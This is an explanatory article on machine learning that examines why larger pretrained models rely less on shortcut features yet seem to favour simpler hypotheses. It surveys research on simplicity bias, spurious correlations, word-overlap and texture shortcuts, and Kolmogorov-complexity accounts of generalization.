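# How larger models can rely less on shortcuts yet prefer simpler hypotheses

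## Shortcuts, simplicity bias and the apparent conflict

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent, until the network's outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. A larger model has more parameters. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Larger models with broad prior training often rely less on shortcuts than smaller ones do. Larger models also seem to favour simpler rules more strongly. These two findings seem to conflict because most accounts take shortcuts to be the simple rules.

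Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The network has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network, ResNet50, reached 97.3% accuracy on test images with the same mix as the training set, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The bird is the target feature, the property that determines the label. The network was also using the background as a shortcut, even though it is a spurious feature, one that only accompanies the label in the training data.

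That ResNet50 had already gone through pretraining, which is broad training on a large dataset, in this case the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Sagawa and colleagues then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the narrower bird task.

Training can produce the background rule because several rules usually fit the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on the training pictures and on any test pictures made the same way. A small fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes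 changed position. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule, so the choice depended on the learner's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that settle such choices.

Simplicity bias, one part of the apparent conflict, is the tendency of networks to learn a rule that is simpler, by some stated measure, than other rules that fit the data. The rest of the argument depends on which measure is used.

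### Simplicity in bits

The most general measure is description length, the number of bits it takes to state a rule, or to state data with the help of a rule, in a given code. Its idealized form is Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic information theory*, a 2008 introduction to the subject, describes this as the length of the shortest program that prints an object and then halts. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because one line of code prints them. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the full list prints the results of a million coin tosses. Rules have a complexity too, because they are also programs. A rule for classifying pictures, for example, takes in a picture and returns a label.

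Kolmogorov complexity is of limited use here because no algorithm can compute it in general and its value depends on the programming language. Experimenters therefore use proxies, such as how well something compresses or how many examples a network needs to learn it. Changing the language changes the value by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This constant is negligible for very long objects, but it can be large enough to reverse which of two short rules counts as simpler.

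Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn description length into an account of when a learner takes a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to write down all the training labels as briefly as possible, in two parts: first the rule, then whatever corrections the rule leaves over. For a rule p and a dataset of inputs x with labels y,

total length = L(p) + the sum over all examples of −log₂ p(y | x).

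L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and it is counted once. The second term adds bits for each example, but only a few when the rule gives the correct label a high probability. If a better rule takes ΔL more bits to state and saves an average of ΔD bits per example, it gives a shorter total once the number of examples exceeds ΔL/ΔD.

For example, suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right for 95% of images, while the bird rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the background rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the bird rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 3,100 images. If the bird rule took 500 bits, it would do so after about 1,400. If the background matched the label in every image, ΔD would be zero and no amount of data would favour the bird rule.

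Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits, with colour as the spurious feature in one set of experiments. They trained networks from random starting parameters on datasets of different sizes and recorded where the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another. The predicted and observed switching points matched closely, with a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations, though the tasks were small and artificial.

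### Why researchers equate shortcuts with simple rules

The usual source for equating shortcuts with simple features is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Shah and colleagues considered earlier notions of simplicity vague, so they measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. Telling white swans from bears by colour takes close to a single straight cut, which fails only on polar bears, while telling them apart by shape takes a more intricate boundary.

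Each point in their synthetic data has 50 coordinates, any one of which predicts the label perfectly. In a linear coordinate, the two classes lie on either side of zero, so one cut separates them. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate along five stretches, so separating them takes four cuts, and a 7-slab takes six. In one dataset, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs. In another, one is a 5-slab and the other 49 are 7-slabs, so 5-slabs are the complex features in the first dataset and the simplest in the second. A third dataset has 50,000 training images, each with an MNIST handwritten digit stacked on a small CIFAR-10 photograph. Zeros always appear above cars, and ones always appear above trucks.

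To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled either the simplest feature or all the complex features together across the test examples, which removed any information the shuffled features carried about the label. They measured how well the network's outputs still separated the classes using AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On the synthetic data, AUC fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simplest feature but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the complex ones. The networks had ignored the 49 complex features, even though each one predicted the label perfectly. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

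On the picture data, four well-known image architectures likewise used the digit and ignored the photograph. The photographs were still informative, since one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy using only them. Networks could also learn the slabs, reaching 100% accuracy with the same amount of data after Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate.

In perhaps the most striking result, the networks used only the simple linear coordinate even though it was less predictive than the alternatives. It now had 95% predictive power, while every 7-slab remained perfectly predictive. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data and between 98.4% and 99.9% on training data, which suggests that they memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a slab.

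Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer, on data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and noise in the remaining coordinates. Training makes the weights on the linear coordinate larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. The slab weights hardly change during training.

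None of these datasets contains a naturally occurring shortcut. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious features are also simple, in which case an extreme simplicity bias would explain why networks rely on them. Later work often treats this hypothesis as settled. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the learning of spurious features to their relative simplicity. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), on reasoning in language models, formally assumes that shortcuts take far fewer examples to learn from a random initialization than causal reasoning does. The bias seen in the experiments has proved hard to remove. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, knows of no generic remedy for simplicity bias and lists increased model size among the remedies that fell short for Shah and colleagues.

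In the original picture data, the digit matched the label in every training image. But *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lowered the match to 99% and 95% in similar stacked images, and the networks then learned the complex half well. This agrees with the two-part arithmetic, in which a perfect match is the only case where more data cannot help. The noisy linear coordinate shows, however, that networks do not always learn the complex feature when the match is imperfect, at least at the sample sizes Shah and colleagues used.

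Kirichenko and colleagues also separated what a network has learned from what it uses. A network's representation is the set of internal features it computes from its input, and a final layer weighs those features to produce the answer. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network reached 73.8% accuracy on the worst group when backgrounds matched the birds in 95% of training images. The same network scored 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. With matching backgrounds in every training image, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. So the representation contained the features needed to recognize the birds, even though the network's answers depended on the background.

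### The conflict as an argument

With these terms in place, the puzzle takes four lines.

1. Among rules that fit the training data, larger models favour simpler rules more strongly than smaller models do.
2. Where the data allow both, the shortcut is a simpler rule than the one that uses the target feature.
3. So larger models should rely on shortcuts more than smaller models do.
4. Many larger pretrained models rely on shortcuts less.

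Lines 1 and 2 imply line 3, which line 4 contradicts. Line 2 is the weak point as written, because it calls the shortcut simpler without naming a measure, though one could also dispute lines 1 or 4, since the evidence for each has limits. Line 3 follows only if "simpler" means the same thing in lines 1 and 2. Line 1 concerns the strength of the bias, or how sharply preference falls as complexity rises. A model could have a very strong bias and still rank the shortcut as the more complex of the two rules.

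Even with the measure held fixed, line 2 has exceptions. Marty and colleagues gave some of their digit images a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. The watermark was spurious but highly predictive, and it was more complex than the shape of the digit because a network had to memorize the patterns to use it. With moderate amounts of data, simplicity bias kept the networks relying on the digit, which was the target feature, but with more data they switched to the watermark.

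The larger problem is that how simple a rule is depends on the learner. In the star and moon pictures, the location rule is short when stated in terms of pixels, and the fully connected network found it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network would not take this shortcut on the same pictures, because by design it applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

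Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, got a similar reversal from a smaller change. They used a ten-class version of the stacked digits and photographs. With ReLU, a very common choice for the curve that each unit of a network applies to its input, the network relied on the digit and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. Curves that they optimized for one half of the image made the network rely more on that half, even though the description of each rule in terms of pixels had not changed. The shift was partial. Photograph accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and long training brought the network back to mainly simple features.

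Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared a wider range of learners. They ranked pairs of image classes by how hard they were for each model to tell apart. The models included small networks trained from scratch and classifiers that read the representations of large pretrained networks, one of them pretrained on a billion Instagram images. The rankings all agreed to some extent, so part of the difficulty lies in the data, but some agreed only weakly. A measure taken from the data alone, the distance between the average images of two classes, explained almost none of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.058). A simple measure of the raw data can therefore be a poor guide to what will be easy for a given model, though a less crude one might explain more.

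Pretraining matters most for line 4. The assumption in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* is about the number of examples when training from a random start, and the networks of Shah and colleagues learned their features from the task data. A pretrained network already represents many visible properties of birds when it begins the bird task, so the bird rule may need only a short addition. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining lowers L(p) in their formula for the robust rule before fine-tuning begins. In the invented example above, this is the drop from 1,000 bits to 500.

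Line 2 can therefore mean two things, depending on the measure of complexity. The first measure is raw-input complexity, the description length of a rule stated in pixels, characters or words. By this measure, line 2 is plausible for many familiar shortcuts, but line 1 would have to hold for the same measure, and a pretrained model has no obvious reason to rank rules by their length in pixels. The second measure is how complex a rule is for a particular model, given the features it already has. By this measure, whether the shortcut is the simpler rule is an open question for every model and task, and the answer can change as models grow.

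## Evidence that larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts

Ordinary test scores cannot show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut usually works on ordinary test items too. Researchers therefore train a model on ordinary data and then test it on two special groups of items: one where the shortcut gives the right answer and one where it gives the wrong answer. A model that relies on the shortcut does well on the first group and badly on the second. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, turned this into a single number:

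gap = accuracy where the shortcut is right − accuracy where the shortcut is wrong.

The shortcut in their study was word overlap. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. When the sentences share most of their words, the second often does follow from the first, so judging by overlap works well on ordinary data. It fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctors", a pair from HANS, which is a test set built to expose such shortcuts. In the part that Bandel and colleagues used, every pair has high overlap, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them.

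A model that relied only on word overlap would have a gap of 100 points on HANS. A model that classified every pair correctly would have a gap of zero, but so would one that guessed at random. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies used to calculate it.

### Word overlap in small and large language models

Bandel and colleagues ran the test on three tasks. For inference, they fine-tuned models on about 393,000 sentence pairs and tested them on HANS. For paraphrase detection, they fine-tuned them on about 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora and tested them on 677 pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". The third task was to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. No suitable test set existed, so they paid crowdworkers to reword questions until most of each question's words also appeared in the passage,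 which produced 365 examples.

The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models from 2018 to 2020. The base versions have about 110 million parameters and the large versions about 355 million. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each model six times and took the median result after one pass through the training data and after six. Each cell in the table gives the base version's result first and the large version's second.

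| Task and model | Passes | Ordinary validation accuracy | Accuracy, shortcut right | Accuracy, shortcut wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 1 | 83.8 → 84.9 | 97.3 → 91.1 | 3.6 → 27.6 | 93.7 → 63.5 |
| Inference, BERT | 6 | 84.5 → 85.8 | 62.0 → 82.6 | 43.5 → 68.0 | 18.5 → 14.6 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 1 | 85.9 → 87.8 | 99.4 → 99.8 | 9.7 → 81.4 | 89.7 → 18.4 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 6 | 87.1 → 89.3 | 98.0 → 99.6 | 76.8 → 92.4 | 21.2 → 7.2 |
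| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 1 | 89.4 → 89.1 | 93.7 → 95.0 | 9.3 → 19.0 | 84.4 → 76.0 |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 6 | 91.6 → 91.9 | 90.1 → 94.8 | 21.9 → 23.9 | 68.2 → 70.9 |
| Paraphrase, ELECTRA | 1 | 90.0 → 90.8 | 89.3 → 98.4 | 17.5 → 23.9 | 71.8 → 74.5 |
| Paraphrase, ELECTRA | 6 | 91.8 → 92.5 | 89.5 → 93.7 | 35.1 → 42.0 | 54.4 → 51.7 |
| Answerability, ELECTRA | 1 | 83.5 → 90.3 | 90.8 → 89.5 | 53.7 → 71.4 | 37.1 → 18.1 |
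| Answerability, ELECTRA | 6 | 83.5 → 91.0 | 90.5 → 91.1 | 54.6 → 72.3 | 35.9 → 18.8 |

(For RoBERTa-large on inference after six passes, Bandel and colleagues print a gap of 4.2, but their two accuracies differ by 7.2.)

The clearest result comes from RoBERTa on natural language inference after one pass through the training data. The base and large versions differed by only 1.9 points on ordinary validation items, but the base version got 9.7% of the misleading pairs right and the large version got 81.4%.

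Longer fine-tuning also shrank the gap on inference, but a model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. After six passes, BERT-base had a gap of only 18.5 points, close to BERT-large's 14.6. Averaged over both groups, though, BERT-base was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, while BERT-large was right 75% of the time. BERT-base had largely stopped following the overlap rule but had not learned a good replacement.

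The paraphrase results are mixed. The gap was slightly wider in the large version of ELECTRA after one pass and of RoBERTa after six, because the large version improved more on the pairs where overlap works than on the misleading pairs. The large version did better on misleading items in all ten comparisons, but the best paraphrase model got only 42% of the misleading pairs right, so the larger models still relied heavily on overlap.

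The gap on answerability roughly halved, but ordinary accuracy also rose by about 7 points, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model was better at the task.

The trend was also uneven. Bandel and colleagues tested three smaller BERT models on inference as well. From the smallest model, with 4 million parameters, to BERT-large, the gaps after one pass were 99.7, 91.3, 71.2, 93.7 and 63.5. Part of this unevenness could be chance. In *UNMASK* (2026), a more recent study of shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT-base reached 84.6% on ordinary inference items but 9.5% on HANS pairs where overlap misleads, with a spread of 9.8 points on the second figure. With that much variation, comparing single runs of two models would reveal little about the effect of size.

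### A difference that may predate fine-tuning

Bandel and colleagues suspected that the larger models already generalized better before fine-tuning. To check, they took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles that were newer than the models' training data. They ranked the sentences by the probability that three versions of another language model, GPT-2, assigned to them, then compared the most probable fifth with the least probable fifth.

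They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the words of a text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Size made little difference on the probable sentences, where perplexity was 2.5 for BERT-base and 2.4 for BERT-large, and 2.4 and 2.2 for the smaller and larger RoBERTa models. On the improbable sentences, perplexity fell by 15% for BERT, from 11.2 to 9.5, and by 33% for RoBERTa, from 14.1 to 9.4.

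Bandel and colleagues infer from this that larger models leave pretraining with more skill at unusual text, which might later help them learn from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. They present this link as speculation, and it should be treated as such. The advantage on unusual text may partly be a floor effect, because perplexity on the probable sentences was already near 1, the lowest possible value, and had little room to improve. Between the two smallest BERT models, where there was plenty of room, perplexity fell by almost the same proportion on probable sentences (60%) as on improbable ones (58%).

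The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that pretraining matters. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT, but its pretraining was longer and used much more text. The large versions are about the same size, but after one pass of fine-tuning on inference, they had gaps of 18.4 and 63.5 points.

### Shape and texture in image models

Bandel and colleagues caution that their results concern one shortcut only. The best-known parallel in vision is texture. In ordinary photographs the surface of an object is a good clue to what it is, but the clue fails on a sketch or a silhouette. The standard test uses images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Researchers count how often a model names the object by its shape and how often by its texture:

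shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

People have a shape bias of 96% on this test, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). The largest jump came with ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters. One version reached 87%, which *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) calls the highest value recorded in a vision model by then. Most earlier models scored between 20% and 30%.

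Other results don't fit well with a trend towards higher shape bias in larger models. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that larger CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions, did not necessarily have a higher shape bias than smaller ones, and that fine-tuning moved the models back towards texture. Shape bias can also rise with no change in size. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five versions of ResNet-50 trained on images altered to cause mistakes. The stronger the alterations, the higher the shape bias. But this preference for shape did not make the models robust in general, since they became more vulnerable to random distortions and turning the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

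Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise just because a model gets worse at recognizing textures. Suppose a model names 20 images by shape and 60 by texture, for a shape bias of 25%. If it can no longer recognize 40 of those textures, its shape bias rises to 50%, even though it recognizes no more shapes. Something similar happened in *FlexiViT* (2022), where models that cut images into larger patches had a higher shape bias mainly because they were worse at texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the same problem with the ratio and adds that the altered images do not always contain a recognizable version of each cue.

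In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images, instead of using conflict images, and measured how much performance suffered. By this test, older convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape (small pieces of outline), not texture. Newer architectures and training methods greatly reduced that dependence. Newer image models therefore seem to use different cues from older ones, but the change is probably not a simple shift from texture to shape, and model size is only one of the things that changed.

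Large models still use spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether 15 large models that answer questions about images rely on 124 misleading patterns found in real pictures. Even the best models often did.

### Current language models

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, tested newer language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. They changed five features of the documents that should not affect the answer: writing style, source (the original or a paraphrase by a language model), sentence order, file format, and metadata such as the date. An automatic check discarded any document whose meaning had changed. The robustness rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly both before and after the change, or incorrectly both times.

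Yang and colleagues applied the test to Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Robustness mostly rose with size up to 32 billion parameters. At 72 billion, it fell markedly for style, source and sentence order, but not for format or metadata. Robustness to metadata was high at every size and rose little with scale.

The 72-billion model ended at 78.5% for style and 76.0% for source. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored at least 93.6% on all five features, so the fall does not occur in every model above a certain size. The measure also counts a model as robust if it is wrong both times. And a file format is not quite a shortcut like the bird backgrounds, because no format is tied to a particular answer. The test measures how easily irrelevant features disturb a model, which is related to shortcut use but not the same.

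Answer order in a multiple-choice test is closer to a true shortcut, because a model can prefer option A regardless of its content. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, then C, then D, and recorded the difference between the best and worst accuracy. They tested models as large as DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) with four kinds of prompt.

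| Model | Average difference in English (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 20.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 3.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2, size undisclosed | 4.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale significantly reduces the bias. In these figures, though, nearly all of the reduction occurs between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Much of that reduction comes from one kind of prompt, on which the smallest model's accuracy varied by 56.9 points. Without that kind of prompt, the averages for the two smallest models are 8.6 and 5.1.

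Asking a model to reason before it answers made a comparable difference. For Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, it cut the variation from 12.1 points to 2.7 when the prompt contained no worked examples. But reasoning doesn't always make models more robust. Yang and colleagues found the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 less robust than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. The variation also depended on language. With the same reasoning prompt, GPT-5.2 varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

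Larger models also resist false statements better. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put a claim such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" in front of a question about Germany's capital. They measured how much this raised the model's internal score for "Munich". Across the Cerebras-GPT family, the rise shrank from 9.69 in the model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in the one with 13 billion. It roughly followed a power law,

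rise = a × N^(−0.33),

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in size therefore cut the effect of the false claim by a little more than half. The effect of an arbitrary, meaningless word grew with size in the same models.

How much size helps therefore depends heavily on what is misleading the model. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) compares several kinds of flaw inserted into a chain of reasoning. With each tenfold increase in size, robustness to a planted arithmetic error rose by 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness to superfluous steps rose by only 0.006, because even small models could already ignore them. The model family also matters. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), accuracy varied less with question format for the larger Qwen2.5-VL model than for the smaller one (2.6 points against 7.1), but in Gemma-3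 it varied more for the larger model (5.9 against 3.9).

### Parameters, data and the fine-tuning task

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in more than the number of parameters. ViT-22B learned from about 4 billion images, whereas ImageNet has little more than a million. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 come from different companies with different training methods. When Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 image models trained on between one million and one billion images, the largest gain in robustness to unfamiliar images came from more training data rather than a more advanced architecture.

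A few comparisons hold the training data fixed, and larger models still do better in them. ViT-e, which has 4 billion parameters, was trained on the same images as the larger ViT-22B. After fine-tuning at the same resolution, both scored 90.44% on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, ViT-e scored 70.6% and ViT-22B scored 74.6%. Bandel and colleagues found a similar pattern, with equal scores on ordinary items and a difference on harder ones, but ObjectNet does not isolate any single shortcut.

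The Pythia language models differ in size but were all trained on the same text in the same order. Kukreja and colleagues found that false statements had less influence on larger models in this family too, with an exponent of −0.26 rather than −0.33. The number of parameters alone therefore seems to account for part of the trend.

All of these models were trained broadly before being tested or fine-tuned on the task. Shah and colleagues' networks had no such training, and making them larger did not fix their reliance on shortcuts.

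Even with pretraining, the fine-tuning data can cancel the benefit of size. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to, always appeared in its own sentence pattern. All three models completed at least 92% of the facts correctly with the usual pattern. Accuracy fell by 51, 41 and 54 points respectively when the same facts appeared in a pattern that belonged to another subject. The training data contained no exceptions to the link between pattern and subject, just as when the background matches the bird in every image. Such data don't favor the better rule over the shortcut, whatever the model's size.

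## Evidence that larger models favour simpler hypotheses

Line 1 of the argument is that larger models favour simpler rules more strongly than smaller models do. Writers who defend it often fail to separate three claims: that networks with random parameters mostly compute simple functions, that training selects simple functions from among those that fit the data, and that one or both of these tendencies grow with size. There is good evidence for the first two claims, mostly from small networks. But both could hold equally for networks of every size, in which case line 1 would be false.

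### Networks with random parameters

For a network that sorts inputs into classes, a function is a table that lists an answer for each possible input. Every setting of the parameters gives one function, but many settings give the same function, since a small change to a parameter often changes none of the answers. Setting the parameters at random is therefore more likely to give a function that many settings produce than one that few do.

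Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found that simple functions have far more settings. The probability P(f) that random parameters give a function f has an approximate upper limit,

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. The limit falls exponentially as complexity rises. According to Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, complex functions need precisely adjusted parameters, which random sampling is unlikely to hit.

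Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The main network had ten layers of 40 units, each applying an S-shaped curve called tanh. They drew 100 million random settings of its parameters. They measured a function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which counts the distinct patterns a compression program needs to store the string, so a string of 128 zeros scores very low.

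Earlier studies had no good way to change the bias towards simplicity, so the networks' success could have been due to some other property. In networks with tanh activations, Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias by drawing the parameters from a wider distribution. They compared a standard deviation of 1 with one of 8.

Even with the wide spread, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. The networks still mostly produced complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then

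probability of getting complexity K ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is roughly what happened with the narrow spread. If α is 0.5 instead, each function with K = 20 is 1/32 as likely as one with K = 10, but there are 1,024 times as many of them, so the network produces functions of the higher complexity 32 times as often.

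The exponent α precisely defines the strength of the bias. Under this definition, line 1 would require α to rise with model size.

### Which functions training finds

Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. Such a training set is consistent with 2^64 functions, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the narrow-spread networks did much better than the wide-spread ones. The narrow-spread networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the wide-spread networks usually learned a more complex one. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

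Mingard and colleagues could also predict the outcome of training from the random networks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending up with a function after m training examples is approximately

P(f | m examples) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m,

where ε(f) is the share of all inputs on which f is wrong. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples perfectly. After grouping functions by complexity, they compared this prediction with networks trained from 1,000 starting points and training sets. The prediction captured the main trends across targets of different complexity and training sets of different sizes.

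Much of training's preference for simple functions therefore seems to come from the way parameters map to functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites another kind of experiment, which doesn't use gradient descent. Researchers drew random parameters until a network fit the training data, and these networks generalized competitively with trained ones. As *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) explains, this takes about 1/p attempts if a fraction p of all parameter settings fits the data, and p is larger when the target is simple. Teney and colleagues could not reproduce the result with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. These experiments don't rule out a further bias from gradient descent, and Mingard and colleagues expect one to matter in large language models.

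Teney and colleagues also showed that the bias towards simplicity depends on the network's activation function. They computed the outputs of random networks on a grid of inputs and measured complexity by how rapidly the outputs varied across the grid, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. Networks with ReLU activations produced simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested, but with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, larger weights made the functions much more complex.

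Teney and colleagues then tested which of two cues trained networks would learn. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of coloured pixels. The label was a number between 0 and 1 that rose with both the digit and the colour's intensity, so a network could rely on either. After training, they randomized one cue at a time to see which the network used. They varied the network's initial complexity by changing the curve and a constant multiplier that acts like a larger weight scale.

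Networks that started with low complexity learned the colour more easily. Those that started with intermediate complexity learned the digit best, and accuracy on the digit fell again at higher complexity. In this experiment, a stronger simplicity bias meant more reliance on a shortcut. The networks had two layers and were trained from scratch, and colour was the simpler cue at the pixel level.

In a separate test, Teney and colleagues started training from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones. Training did not end in a complex solution, so the starting point did not determine how complex the trained network was. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the random network and the trained one.

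Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can also have a strong bias towards simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on transformers trained to learn functions of a few binary inputs. Their bias was so extreme that the researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn. Like the networks of Shah and colleagues, which ignored 49 perfectly predictive features, these transformers are evidence that training favours simple functions, but not that larger models favour them more.

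### Does the bias grow with size?

In random networks, greater size seems to have little effect on the preference for simplicity or to weaken it. Teney and colleagues found that width, the number of units in each layer, had no effect on complexity. Adding layers made no difference with ReLU but increased complexity with tanh. Mingard and colleagues found that networks 40 units wide closely matched calculations for infinitely wide ones. They also found that adding layers to their tanh networks worsened generalization on standard sets of small images, which they attribute to a weaker simplicity bias.

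Language models have a different architecture, but the one comparison of them by depth offers no better evidence that larger models favour simpler hypotheses. Teney and colleagues generated sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2 and found that extra layers magnified the differences between activation functions but did not make the sequences consistently simpler. If larger language models have a stronger bias towards simplicity, it probably comes from training or the data.

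The main evidence that larger models favour simpler hypotheses comes from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024). In it, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on integer sequences built from small arithmetic expressions, using addition, multiplication and integer division. Each expression could contain only the number 2 and the position i in the sequence, counted from zero. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. An expression can be drawn as a tree with an operation at each branching point. They measured the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest code for a tree that produces it.

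Goldblum and colleagues gave the models 30 numerical tokens of each sequence and recorded the probability the models assigned to them. This probability fell roughly exponentially as the sequences became more complex. The pattern was strongest in the largest models. Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than the much smaller Ada did.

This result may mean that Davinci has a stronger preference for simple sequences, or just that it is better at recognizing the rule behind them. A model that cannot work out how 0, 3, 8, 15 continues has to spread its probability over many continuations, whatever it prefers. Goldblum and colleagues found that the larger models became confident faster as they saw more of a sequence, which supports the second reading. The test also compares different sequences, whereas line 1 is about a choice between rules that fit the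 same data.

Goldblum and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 shows more clearly what training contributes. They generated binary sequences of length 10 from randomly initialized copies and measured complexity by the length of the shortest block that repeats to form the sequence. A sequence of zeros has complexity 1, and one that alternates between 0 and 1 has complexity 2. The untrained models produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and this preference was stronger in pretrained models. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the difference to training on structured text. However, the experiment compares pretrained models with untrained ones, not large models with small ones.

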